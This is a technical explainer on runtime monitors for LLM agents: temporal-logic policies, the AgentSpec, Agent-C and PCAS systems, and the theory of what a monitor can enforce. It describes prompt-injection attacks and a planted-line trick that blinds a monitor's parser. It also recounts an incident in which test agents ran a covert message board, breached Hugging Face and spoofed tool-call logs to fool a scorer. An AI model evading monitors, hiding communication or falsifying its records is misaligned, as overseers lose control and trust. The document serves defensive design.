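To check whether approvals are simply hard to record, they examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Its policy tells the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of those runs (52.5 percent), the user gave permission before the agent made the change, so recordings can contain approvals if the user gets a turn to give them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. The 70 and 29 percent figures mostly measure how well the type of action predicts an attack, so they are little help in predicting how the support agent's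 e-mail policy would perform in a shop where staff do approve recipients.

When the recordings contain usable history, it helps distinguish attacks from harmless runs. In two banking runs, for example, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an e-mail. The team replaced the money rule with one that flags a transfer only if its payee hasn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. They wrote a similar rule for e-mail recipients in the office tasks.

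| Single rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| E-mail to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

With so few harmless runs, the improvement could be luck. In a larger pool of runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 office runs, so the benefit is real, though modest for e-mail.

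### Which parts of the trace to trust

The new rules rely on payee information in the trace, and an attacker can write part of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the text the agent reads, naming the attacker's account in the format of an account data entry. The rule then treated the attacker as a known payee and stopped flagging 94 percent of the 403 banking attacks it had caught. With a similar line, 99 percent of the 203 attacks flagged in the office tasks also went unflagged. The trick works even if the model ignores the line, because the monitor's parser reads it. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose had no effect, since the parser looks only for structured entries.

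A monitor that accepts payees only from tool results can still be tricked, because an e-mail with planted text also reaches the agent as a tool result. The office rule had this restriction and failed anyway. The team then changed the rule to trust a value only if it came back in the response to a lookup the agent had issued. Planted text isn't a response to a lookup, so the trick failed in every run. The rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before.

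The weak and repaired rules gave identical results on recordings without a planted line, so testing without an attacker can't distinguish them. The repaired rule still fails if the attacker can forge a lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. The support agent may be exposed here, since customers can often edit their own records and an address in a record proves only that someone typed it there.

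For every item that can change a verdict, the developer should therefore ask who could have written it. For the support agent, the answers look roughly like this:

| Item in the trace | Who can write it | What the monitor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Name and arguments of a held tool call | The model | What the agent is requesting |
| Text of an e-mail or web page | Anyone | Nothing about permission |
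| Answer to a lookup | The tool, and anyone who can edit its data | A fact about the data, if the answer matches a real lookup |
| Approval through the separate channel | An authorised person | Permission for the recipient it names |
| The model's messages and reasoning | The model, perhaps under the influence of planted text | Grounds for suspicion, but never permission |

Ferrando tested whether an agent could get a report sent by claiming, in the request's own arguments, that someone had approved it. The abstraction ignored the claim, and the gate blocked the report. In the last row of the table, statements that count against the agent are more credible than statements in its favor, because a model gains nothing by falsely confessing to a plan to leak records. A monitor can reasonably pause the run if the support agent's reasoning mentions such a plan, but if the reasoning says that a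 manager has agreed, the monitor still has to wait for the manager.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields as the minimum that a recording needs before anyone can test stateful policies on it. For a 40-dollar refund by the support agent, they might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:32:07, from a trusted clock |
| actor | Support agent 3 |
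| tool | issue_refund |
| action | Committing money |
| object | Order 5512 |
| recipient | Customer A |
| source | Lookup of customer A's record |
| approval_id | Approval 881 |
| session_id | Session 207 |
| state_before | 300 dollars refunded today |
| state_after | 340 dollars refunded today |
| trust_domain | Internal customer database |

The recordings in the study contain the tool and the action. They identify the object or the recipient in some runs but not most. They lack the timestamp, the approval, the session, both state fields and the trust domain. Kekatos and colleagues say these would be easy to add because the software around the agent has them when it runs the tool. They also warn that the approval field will stay empty if nobody gets a turn to approve anything.

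The list has no field to distinguish an attempted action from a completed one, and the monitor must tell them apart to total refunds correctly. A developer can add such a field, or log one event when the agent requests a refund and another when the payment service confirms it.

### How far the state should reach

A developer also has to decide which later requests an event in the monitor's memory can affect, and the answer differs across parts of the support agent's policy.

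| Scope | Example | What goes wrong with another scope |
|---|---|---|
| One call | No single refund above 500 dollars | Nothing, since the rule needs no memory |
| One task | Approval to write to the courier about customer A's parcel | If it lasts all session, it can also cover an e-mail about customer C |
| One session | The agent has read a customer record | If the monitor forgets this after each task, the record is still in the prompt |
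| All agents | Refunds to one customer today | If each agent has its own total, two agents can pay 400 dollars each |

The e-mail policy handles the second row indirectly, because a read of customer C's record cancels the earlier approval. But if the agent read both records before the approval, nothing cancels it. A stricter policy would attach each approval to a task, as Ferrando did with incident identifiers.

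As a rule of thumb, permissions should be as narrow as the work allows, while restrictions should cover everything the risk could affect. Wide restrictions lead to more denials and require every gate to consult one shared record. If two agents request refunds at the same moment, the monitor must also check and update the total in a single step, or both requests may pass against the old total. AgenticRV doesn't solve this automatically. Ferrando's tests use one request at a time, and the developer has to supply separate state for tasks that overlap.

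Information can also move between agents. For example, one support agent might read a customer record and save it in a shared folder. A second agent, which has never called the record tool, might then open the file and e-mail it to a stranger. If each agent has its own monitor state, the second agent's state is still "no record read", so the gate allows the e-mail.

### The Hugging Face incident

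Something similar happened on a large scale in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same package server. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, writing messages as directory names, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

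One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board for other agents to use. A monitor that followed only one of the other agents would have had no record of where the credentials came from.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the company tested these agents without the classifiers that block hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The tests also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI did monitor models' written reasoning, but mainly in internal coding work rather than in research tests like these.

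The only monitoring left was of the infrastructure, and it did raise alarms. On 27 June a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to test agents and found that they were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. At that time, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

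The case supports keeping state across agents and across alarms, but it doesn't prove that a monitor that watched each agent separately would have failed. OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company also claims that its monitoring of reasoning, which now covers sequences of activity, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own tests, made with hindsight, and METR's investigation didn't cover how well safeguards worked.

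The evidence about the traces is firmer. The transcripts METR received had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because resets of the agents' containers had erased it.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents falsified some tool calls. They broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that runs the calls, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, and where the agents stated a motive in their reasoning, it was to fool the automated scorer. The steps that set up the deception were still visible in the transcripts.

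OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR hadn't read OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The shop shouldn't rely on such logs alone. It can compare the monitor's daily refund total with the payment service's ledger, which the agent can't edit, and pause refunds if the two don't match.

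## Writing the policy and turning it into a monitor

Once the monitor receives the right events, it needs a rule precise enough for software to apply. So far, the support agent's e-mail policy has been an English sentence, and the monitor's state was designed by hand to match it. That works for one rule, but a team with thirty rules would rather write each one as a formula and have a program derive the state.

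### "Once" and "since"

Past-time temporal logic is ordinary true-or-false logic with extra operators for earlier events. A formula has a value at every step of the trace, and the value can change from one step to the next. The e-mail policy needs two operators:

- *once p* is true at a step if *p* is true at that step or was true at any earlier one.
- *p since q* is true at a step if *q* is true at that step or was true at some earlier one, and *p* has been true at every step after it.

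The policy is then

$$\text{sendOutside} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{once read}) \lor ((\neg\text{read})\ \text{since approve}).$$

The arrow means "if ... then", $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". Under this policy, the agent may request an e-mail to an outside address only if it has never read a customer record, or if a person has given approval and the agent has read no record since. The formula is automatically true at every step without such a request.

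Both operators depend only on the present and the past, so the monitor can reach a verdict before the e-mail is sent. A rule about the future, such as "a confirmation must follow every refund", depends on later events, which limits how a monitor can enforce it.

### Deriving the two-bit monitor

*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) gives a method that avoids a naive monitor's search of the whole trace at every request. The method computes an operator's current value from the current event and the operator's value one step earlier, so the monitor stores only that earlier value.

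The monitor stores *once read* as a bit, R, which is true if the agent is reading a record now or if R was true at the previous step.

For *(not read) since approve*, call the bit A. If the current event is an approval, A is true, because there are no later steps in which a read could have cancelled it. If the approval came earlier, A is true exactly when the current event isn't a read and A was true at the previous step. So

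$$R_i = \text{read}_i \lor R_{i-1}, \qquad A_i = \text{approve}_i \lor (\neg\text{read}_i \land A_{i-1}),$$

where $\land$ means "and", and both bits start as false. The policy fails only if the agent requests an outside e-mail while both permitted alternatives are false, which means that R is true and A is false. The whole monitor fits in a few lines:

```
for each event e:
    R = (e is read) or R
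    A = (e is approve) or (e is not read and A)
    if e is sendOutside and R and not A: deny
```

Here it is on a run of seven events:

| Step | Event | R | A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch a web page | No | No | |
| 2 | Read a record | Yes | No | |
| 3 | Request outside e-mail | Yes | No | Deny |
| 4 | Person approves | Yes | Yes | |
| 5 | Request outside e-mail | Yes | Yes | Allow |
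| 6 | Read a record | Yes | No | |
| 7 | Request outside e-mail | Yes | No | Deny |

The method works for any formula made from these operators. The monitor keeps one bit for each "once" or "since" and updates inner operators before the ones that contain them. Its memory depends on the length of the formula, so the e-mail monitor still stores two bits after a million events.

### Adding recipients and time limits

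The two-bit version leaves out the recipient, so an approval for the courier would also permit an e-mail to a stranger. The events therefore need data:

$$\forall r:\ \text{sendOutside}(r) \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{once read}) \lor ((\neg\text{read})\ \text{since approve}(r)).$$

The symbol $\forall r$ means "for every recipient r". The monitor keeps one R bit for the run and one A bit for each recipient. If a person approves the courier after a read, the courier's A bit becomes true and the stranger's stays false.

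First-order logic can express this because it has variables and phrases such as "for every". A logic with a fixed list of true-or-false symbols can't, since the shop doesn't know in advance which addresses will come up.

The drawback is that memory use now grows with the data. In practice the monitor stores only the addresses whose bit is true, so 40 approvals since the last read take 40 entries, and the next read clears them all. A stricter policy could tie each approval to one customer's record. The monitor would then need an entry for each approved pair of customer and recipient, so 1,000 customers with 50 possible recipients could produce 50,000 entries. A rule that lets entries expire helps when an agent runs for weeks.

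Suppose the shop also wants approvals to expire after 24 hours. The formula then needs a time limit on "since", and the monitor stores the time of the latest approval in place of each A bit. If a person approves the courier at 9:00 on Monday and the agent reads no record afterwards, an e-mail at 8:59 on Tuesday passes and one at 9:01 doesn't.

If the shop also required an hour's wait after approval, the monitor would have to keep several timestamps instead of one. With approvals at 9:00 and 11:30 and a request at 12:00, the 11:30 approval is too recent but the 9:00 one is valid. A monitor that had kept only the latest timestamp would wrongly deny the e-mail.

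Logics with such time limits are called metric, and one that also has variables is called metric first-order temporal logic. MonPoly, the monitor used in the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, accepts formulas of this kind.

### AgentSpec

Few agent developers write temporal logic by hand, and several research groups have designed policy languages for them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, use rules with three parts. The trigger names an event, the check lists conditions, and the enforcement names a response. The support agent's policy could look like this:

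```
rule @outside_email
trigger
    send_email
check
    is_outside_address
    record_read
    !approved_since_last_read
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule fires when every condition under "check" is true, so the developer describes the forbidden situation, whereas the temporal formula describes the permitted one. A rule that fires can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

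AgentSpec hooks into LangChain's agent loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. At each point, it finds the rules whose triggers match, evaluates their conditions and carries out the response of each rule whose conditions are met.

The language has no "once" or "since" operator. Each condition is a Python function that receives the user's instruction and the trajectory so far, so `approved_since_last_read` can search the trajectory or maintain the A bit. The rule is easy to read, but the hard part of the policy is in Python code that someone has to write and check separately.

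Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They tested the code-writing agent on RedCode-Exec, which has 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent planned to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79 percent). The paper's headline figure of over 90 percent matches its table only if two categories are excluded, in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. For side-channel vulnerabilities, the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. The team inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

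The second agent, which controls a household robot, carried out up to 79 percent of hazardous instructions without rules, depending on the category. Adding rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, and the agent's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. With rules, a self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously violated it.

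Evaluating the conditions took only 2.8 milliseconds on average for the code agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds. When a person has to answer, the delay depends on how quickly they respond.

The paper doesn't name the language model that drove these agents. Most of its example rules check the pending action, such as whether the robot is about to pour water over a laptop, so the results are better evidence for well-chosen filters than for rules about an agent's history.

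### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built the order of events into the language itself. Their system, Agent-C, has five predicates:

- *Before*: whenever the agent calls one tool, it must have called another earlier.
- *After*: whenever the agent calls one tool, it must call another later.
- *Seq*: the run must contain a call to one tool followed by a call to another.
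- *Forall*: every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- *Exists*: at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

Rules can include conditions on the tools' arguments, the output of an earlier call, and the current state of a database. One of the team's retail rules lets the agent fetch an order only if it has already looked up the customer by e-mail address and the order belongs to that customer.

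*Before* can require an approval at some earlier time, but the support agent's policy needs an approval since the last read. Compare these two runs:

- read, approve, send, read, approve, send
- read, approve, send, read, send, approve, send

In the second run, the e-mail right after the second read breaks the policy. But suppose every call to a given tool has the same arguments and results. Then every *Before*, *After*, *Seq*, *Forall* and *Exists* statement about these tools has the same value in both runs, so no combination of such statements can permit one run and forbid the other.

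A lookup solves the problem. Suppose the software numbers all events, and a tool called `ask_approval` contacts a person and returns the number of the event at which that person agreed, or zero after a refusal. The policy could then be:

```
before(
    send_email(to=r), state(needs_approval(r)) == true,
    a:ask_approval(to=r2),
    r2 == r && output(a) > state(last_read_number())
)
```

The lookup `needs_approval` is true if the address is outside the company and the agent has read a record. This works, but the lookups now track much of the history the monitor depends on, so they need the same protection from the agent as the monitor's own state.

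Agent-C checks a call while the model is producing it:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, the software rewinds the text and the model generates that argument again.
2. When the call is complete, the software runs the lookups and adds the call to a copy of the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the policy into first-order logic and passes both to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. If there is any way to continue the run that satisfies the policy, the call goes ahead.
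4. If there is none, the software rewinds to the tool's name and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the software adds an error message to the prompt.

Commercial providers don't give outside software the token probabilities that this rewinding requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the call and queries the model again.

Because step 3 looks for a possible continuation, an *After* rule doesn't block anything too early. An agent that must close every file it opens can still open one, because it could close the file later. If the model ends the run without closing the file, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error.

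The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the user wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user throughout. The table gives results without and with Agent-C. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary tasks, and the last is for adversarial ones.

| Model and domain | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Did the forbidden task |
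|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100% | 76.5 → 80.5% | 29.4 → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100% | 71.0 → 73.6% | 3.9 → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100% | 25.5 → 53.3% | 13.7 → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100% | 42.0 → 43.5% | 11.8 → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100% | 38.0 → 42.8% | 2.0 → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100% | 17.3 → 35.8% | 5.9 → 0% |

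Two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, also reached 100 percent.

The solver rejects every call that breaks the formal policy, so the 100 percent figures are expected, and a lower one would have meant a bug. The more useful result is that the agents also completed more tasks, because a rejected call often led to a permitted one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, however, the gain of 1.5 points is barely larger than the reported variation between trials.

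Some rules require the user's confirmation, which Kamath and colleagues have the agent record by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The agent could call this tool when the user hasn't confirmed, and the run would still count as following the policy. The `ask_approval` tool in the sketch above avoids this by contacting a person directly.

The team also wrote AgentSpec rules for the same policies. With Qwen3-32B, these achieved 84 percent conformance in retail and 79 percent in airline. Part of the gap may come from how the team translated the policies, since it was writing rules for a competitor to its own system. The AgentSpec agent completed 38.7 percent of the airline tasks within the policy, slightly more than the Agent-C agent's 35.8 percent.

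With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, compared with 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail. Rewinding avoids some of this overhead. In retail tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, Agent-C used about 360 output tokens per invocation when it could rewind and 600 when it had to query again.

### PCAS

AgentSpec and Agent-C treat history as a list. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list is insufficient when several agents work together, because it doesn't show which information influenced which action. The paper's system, PCAS, records a dependency graph in which each message, tool call or result is a node, with edges from the events that informed it.

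Policies are written in Datalog, a language of rules that derive new facts from known ones. A rule has the form `Head :- Body`, meaning the head is true if everything in the body is true. Two rules define dependence across any number of steps. An event depends on another if an edge connects them, or if it depends on something that depends on the other. Datalog evaluation always ends, in time at most polynomial in the number of facts, so a badly written policy can't leave the gate waiting forever.

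For the support agent, every record that could have influenced an outside e-mail needs a later approval of the recipient:

```
InHistory(x) :- Current(x).
InHistory(x) :- Current(id), Depends(id, x).

Covered(rec, to) :-
    InHistory(p), Approval(p, to), Depends(p, rec).

Denied(a) :-
    Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_email"),
    var to = tool_arg_string(a, "to"),
    recipient_is_external(to),
    InHistory(rec), ReadsRecord(rec),
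    not Covered(rec, to).
```

Here `Current` is the agent's latest message, and `Covered` means that an approval came after the read. With one agent working in sequence, this rule gives the same verdicts as the "since" formula. It also works when one agent reads a record and another sends the e-mail, as long as the graph contains the path between them. If the first agent leaves the data in a shared folder and nobody records that link, PCAS will miss the link, as a separate monitor would. The graph must also place a person's approval after the request that prompted it, or the rule will block legitimate e-mails.

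When an agent attempts an action, the gate holds the action while the policy engine evaluates the rules on everything it depends on. The action goes ahead if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. After a denial, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion that the policy's author attached to the rule. The engine updates its conclusions as new nodes arrive instead of recomputing them from the start.

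The team tested PCAS in three settings. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini read a file with a planted instruction to mail secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a warning in the prompt, it complied in all five trials. Under each of three PCAS configurations, the plans did not leak in any of five trials, and the agent still completed a legitimate e-mail task every time. One configuration blocked external e-mail once the agent's history contained both untrusted and sensitive data, which is close to what the support shop needs. Trials took 8.5 to 10.4 seconds instead of 5.3, mainly because the agent kept retrying.

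The second setting used six customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model did each task five times, both with the policy only in the prompt and with PCAS but no policy in the prompt:

| Tasks passed | Policy in the prompt | PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
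| All | 43 of 90 (48%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |

These figures, which Palumbo and colleagues call compliance rates, are task pass rates, so even failures that broke no rule lower them. The team also chose each task to provoke a particular violation, so the 45-point improvement doesn't apply to customer service in general.

PCAS added about 20 percent to the running time. The average cost fell by 3 percent, because removing the 2,000-word policy from the prompt saved more than the retries cost.

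However, GPT-5.2 passed the flight-booking task in four of five runs with the written policy but only two with PCAS. The failures included a forgotten passenger and the wrong payment method. The difference could be chance, but the model may also have lacked guidance that was in the removed document. The shop should probably keep its policy in the prompt as well as in the monitor.

The third setting was a group of agents that look for links between drugs and side effects in a US government database. With PCAS, the number of unauthorised queries fell from 42 to none, and the number of correct assessments rose from 14 out of 15 to all 15.

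### Choosing between them

The e-mail policy brings out the main differences:

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | PCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval since the last read | In a Python function | With numbered events and a lookup | In the rules themselves |
| Approval within 24 hours | In a Python function | With a lookup for the time | With timestamps and a helper function |
| Record read by another agent | If the function can consult shared data | If a lookup can consult shared data | If the graph contains the path |
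| Response to a violation | Stop, ask the user, run a set action or have the model reconsider | Generate another call | Deny, with a reason and a suggestion |
| Reported delay | Milliseconds per check | 44% per task with Qwen3-32B | About 20% per task on τ²-bench |

The delays aren't directly comparable, because AgentSpec's figure covers only the check, while the others include the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal. In Agent-C's own tests, AgentSpec added 23 percent per task.

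A developer with one support agent and one such rule doesn't need any of these systems and can write the monitor by hand with one R bit and a set of approved addresses. A policy language becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of rules or the people who review them don't read code. PCAS has the clearest advantage when several agents exchange customer data and the shop can record those exchanges reliably.

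### When the policy itself is wrong

A monitor that enforces the wrong rule will still leak records or block useful work. People can introduce errors when they translate a written policy into a formal one. In the e-mail policy, a very likely mistake is to write *once approve* instead of *(not read) since approve*. Both sound like "a person has approved", but under *once approve* an approval still counts after a later read, so the monitor would allow the final e-mail in the seven-event run.

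Language models make translation easier, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87 percent of the risky programs in unseen cases. Some rules were too narrow: one against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring that also stopped the robot from watering a plant. For the robot, the paper reports 95.6 percent precision and 71 percent recall, but it also gives 95.6 percent as the share of risky cases the rules stopped. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the 71 percent figure is safer to rely on.

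Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy for Agent-C. With the smallest Qwen3 model, the generated policy matched the hand-written one on both conformance and completed tasks. The generated rules weren't identical, though, and tended to include extra checks. Equal scores on 115 tasks also don't show that the two policies would agree in other cases.

A second source of error is a case the author never considered. The e-mail formula has no event for withdrawing an approval, so if a person approves the courier and then changes their mind, A stays true until the next read. Replacing *not read* with *neither read nor withdraw(r)* fixes this and changes one line of the monitor. The English policy also doesn't specify whether one approval covers one e-mail or several. The formula allows several, and the shop should decide whether it wants that.

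The facts a rule relies on can also be wrong. PCAS decides whether to block a flight cancellation based on the customer's reason, which a helper function extracts from the conversation. If the function misreads the reason, the engine will apply a correct rule to a false fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also use Datalog but attach probabilities to such facts.

Rules can also block legitimate work when they are combined. Suppose the shop wants the agent to verify a customer, then look up the order, before it issues a refund. A developer might write that a lookup must come before every refund and that verification must come before every lookup. These rules enforce that sequence, but they also block every lookup for an unverified customer, including one made only to check whether a product is in stock. Kamath and colleagues warn that joining several *Before* rules can have this effect.

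### Replaying old traces

Most of these errors show up if the developer runs the new policy over recorded traces before it blocks anything:

1. Write a short trace for each part of the rule, with the expected verdict beside each request. The seven-event run is a good start. Include violations, because a rule that contains a misspelled tool name never fires and therefore looks perfect on harmless runs.
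2. Replay the logs of finished work and read the denials. Each is either a violation that nobody noticed or a fault in the rule. If most of the blocked e-mails only ask the courier for a delivery date, the rule is too broad.
3. Take a trace that the policy allows and delete the approval. The verdict should change to deny. If it doesn't, the rule is ignoring the approval.
4. After every change to the policy, replay the same logs with the old and new versions, and review the traces on which they disagree.

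For small policies, a program can generate every short trace instead of relying on the logs. With four kinds of event (read, approve, send outside, anything else), there are 64 sequences of three events. Only one of them (approve, read, send) distinguishes the correct formula from the version with *once approve*. Two people can also translate the English policy independently and compare their versions the same way. They can then show whoever wrote the policy each short trace on which the versions disagree.

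The shop can't test the approval rule on old logs if they contain no approvals, and most of the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues replayed contained none. The shop would first have to collect traces in which staff can approve recipients, while the monitor records its verdicts but doesn't block anything yet.

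## What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A shop can translate its policy correctly, test it on old traces, and still find that no gate can enforce it. Whether a policy can be enforced depends on what kind of policy it is and which events the monitor can see and stop. Computer-security researchers developed most of the theory for ordinary programs, so each result needs rechecking for agents.

### Safety and liveness

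Compare two rules for the support agent:

- Never e-mail a customer record to an outside address without approval.
- Eventually answer every complaint.

The first rule is a safety property. A single e-mail can break it, and nothing the agent does later undoes the violation. The second rule is a liveness property. A complaint that has waited three weeks hasn't broken it, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the answer may still come.

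Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give exact definitions. Let $P(\sigma)$ mean that the trace $\sigma$ obeys the policy, and let $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ mean that $\sigma'$ is a beginning of $\sigma$. A policy is a safety property if, for every trace $\sigma$,

$$\neg P(\sigma) \implies \exists\, \text{finite } \sigma' \preceq \sigma\ \ \forall \tau \succeq \sigma' : \neg P(\tau).$$

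In words, every violating trace has a finite beginning after which all continuations are violations too. A policy is a liveness property if

$$\forall\, \text{finite } \sigma\ \ \exists \tau \succeq \sigma : P(\tau),$$

so that every finite trace has some continuation that obeys it. For the complaint rule, that continuation answers whatever is still open.

Any policy on traces that is neither a safety property nor a liveness property is a combination of one of each. An example is "Answer every complaint without disclosing another customer's data." The shop can use a gate to block disclosures and have a person check the queue for unanswered complaints.

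### Three verdicts

A monitor reads a run that hasn't finished, so "obeyed" and "broken" aren't enough. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), use three verdicts:

- Violated: no continuation of the trace obeys the policy.
- Satisfied: every continuation obeys it.
- Undecided: some continuations obey it and others don't.

The e-mail policy stays undecided until a forbidden e-mail goes out, and then it is permanently violated. It never becomes satisfied while the agent can still send mail. A gate can enforce this policy because it only has to deny requests that would make the verdict "violated" and allow everything else. A rule such as "greet the customer at least once" instead changes from undecided to satisfied when the agent greets the customer.

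The monitor's verdict on the complaint rule is always "undecided". After any finite trace, the agent might answer every open complaint and receive no more, which would satisfy the rule, or a new complaint might arrive and never be answered, which would violate it.

Rules of the form "always eventually p", which require p to keep happening forever, have the same problem. No finite number of events can show whether such a rule holds, because p could stop after a million occurrences or begin recurring even if it has never happened. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no final verdict is reachable from it.

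Such rules are common. The team generated monitors for 97 formulas from a public collection of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors (44 in another passage of the paper) had a single state whose verdict was always undecided. The collection predates language-model agents, but "every request gets a reply" is just as natural a rule for a support agent.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) splits the undecided verdict into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". The complaint rule would be presumably violated while any complaint is open and presumably satisfied when none is. The verdict can switch repeatedly between the two. It is a useful signal for a manager, but a gate can't block anything based on it.

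### Why a halting monitor enforces only safety

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken or is about to take, and can only halt the program. His answer is that all of them are safety properties. The argument goes as follows:

1. The monitor receives one run at a time, with no information about the other runs the program could have produced. The policy must therefore be a test that each trace passes or fails on its own.
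2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the trace so far fails the test, the monitor has to stop the run there, even if a later event could put things right, because the run might end before that event. So once a trace has failed, all its continuations must count as failures.
3. The monitor can halt a run only at some particular step. Every violating trace must therefore fail after a finite number of events.
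4. Together, these three conditions define a safety property.

Halting the agent cannot enforce the complaint rule. If a complaint has gone unanswered for a long time and the monitor halts the agent, the agent will never answer it.

Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing.

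The theorem has two useful consequences for safety properties. First, several halting monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies, so the shop can write the refund limit and the e-mail policy separately. Second, a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original one, since ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. A ban on all outside e-mail would enforce the approval rule, but it would also block every legitimate outside message.

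To rule out such solutions, Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if every run it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged. Many safety claims about agents report only soundness, which a gate can achieve by denying every call.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied edit automata, monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action it attempts, or insert one it didn't request. Edit automata can enforce some policies that a monitor limited to halting can't.

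Suppose every refund must have a written reason in the shop's ledger, and the agent usually records it after paying. A run that ends right after the refund breaks this rule, but a run that continues until the agent records the reason obeys it. A monitor that halts the run at the refund would stop agents that were about to write the reason. If the monitor lets the refund through, the run may end with no reason recorded.

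An edit automaton can hold the refund back and report to the agent that it was accepted. The monitor then releases both actions only if the agent writes the reason. Databases treat transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only when the group is complete.

The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property if and only if there are infinitely many points at which the run so far satisfies it. At each of these points the monitor can release what it is holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

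The complaint rule isn't one, because complaints can overlap. In the run "complaint 1, complaint 2, answer 1, complaint 3, answer 2, complaint 4, answer 3" and so on, the agent answers every complaint, but after the first complaint at least one is always open. The monitor could insert a stock answer to each complaint, but it wouldn't be transparent, because it would alter runs in which the agent was going to answer properly.

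A monitor can't suppress every kind of action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of e-mail, where a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, and then suppress the message. Some actions change meaning if delayed. Others need secret keys, and a monitor without the keys can't insert them.

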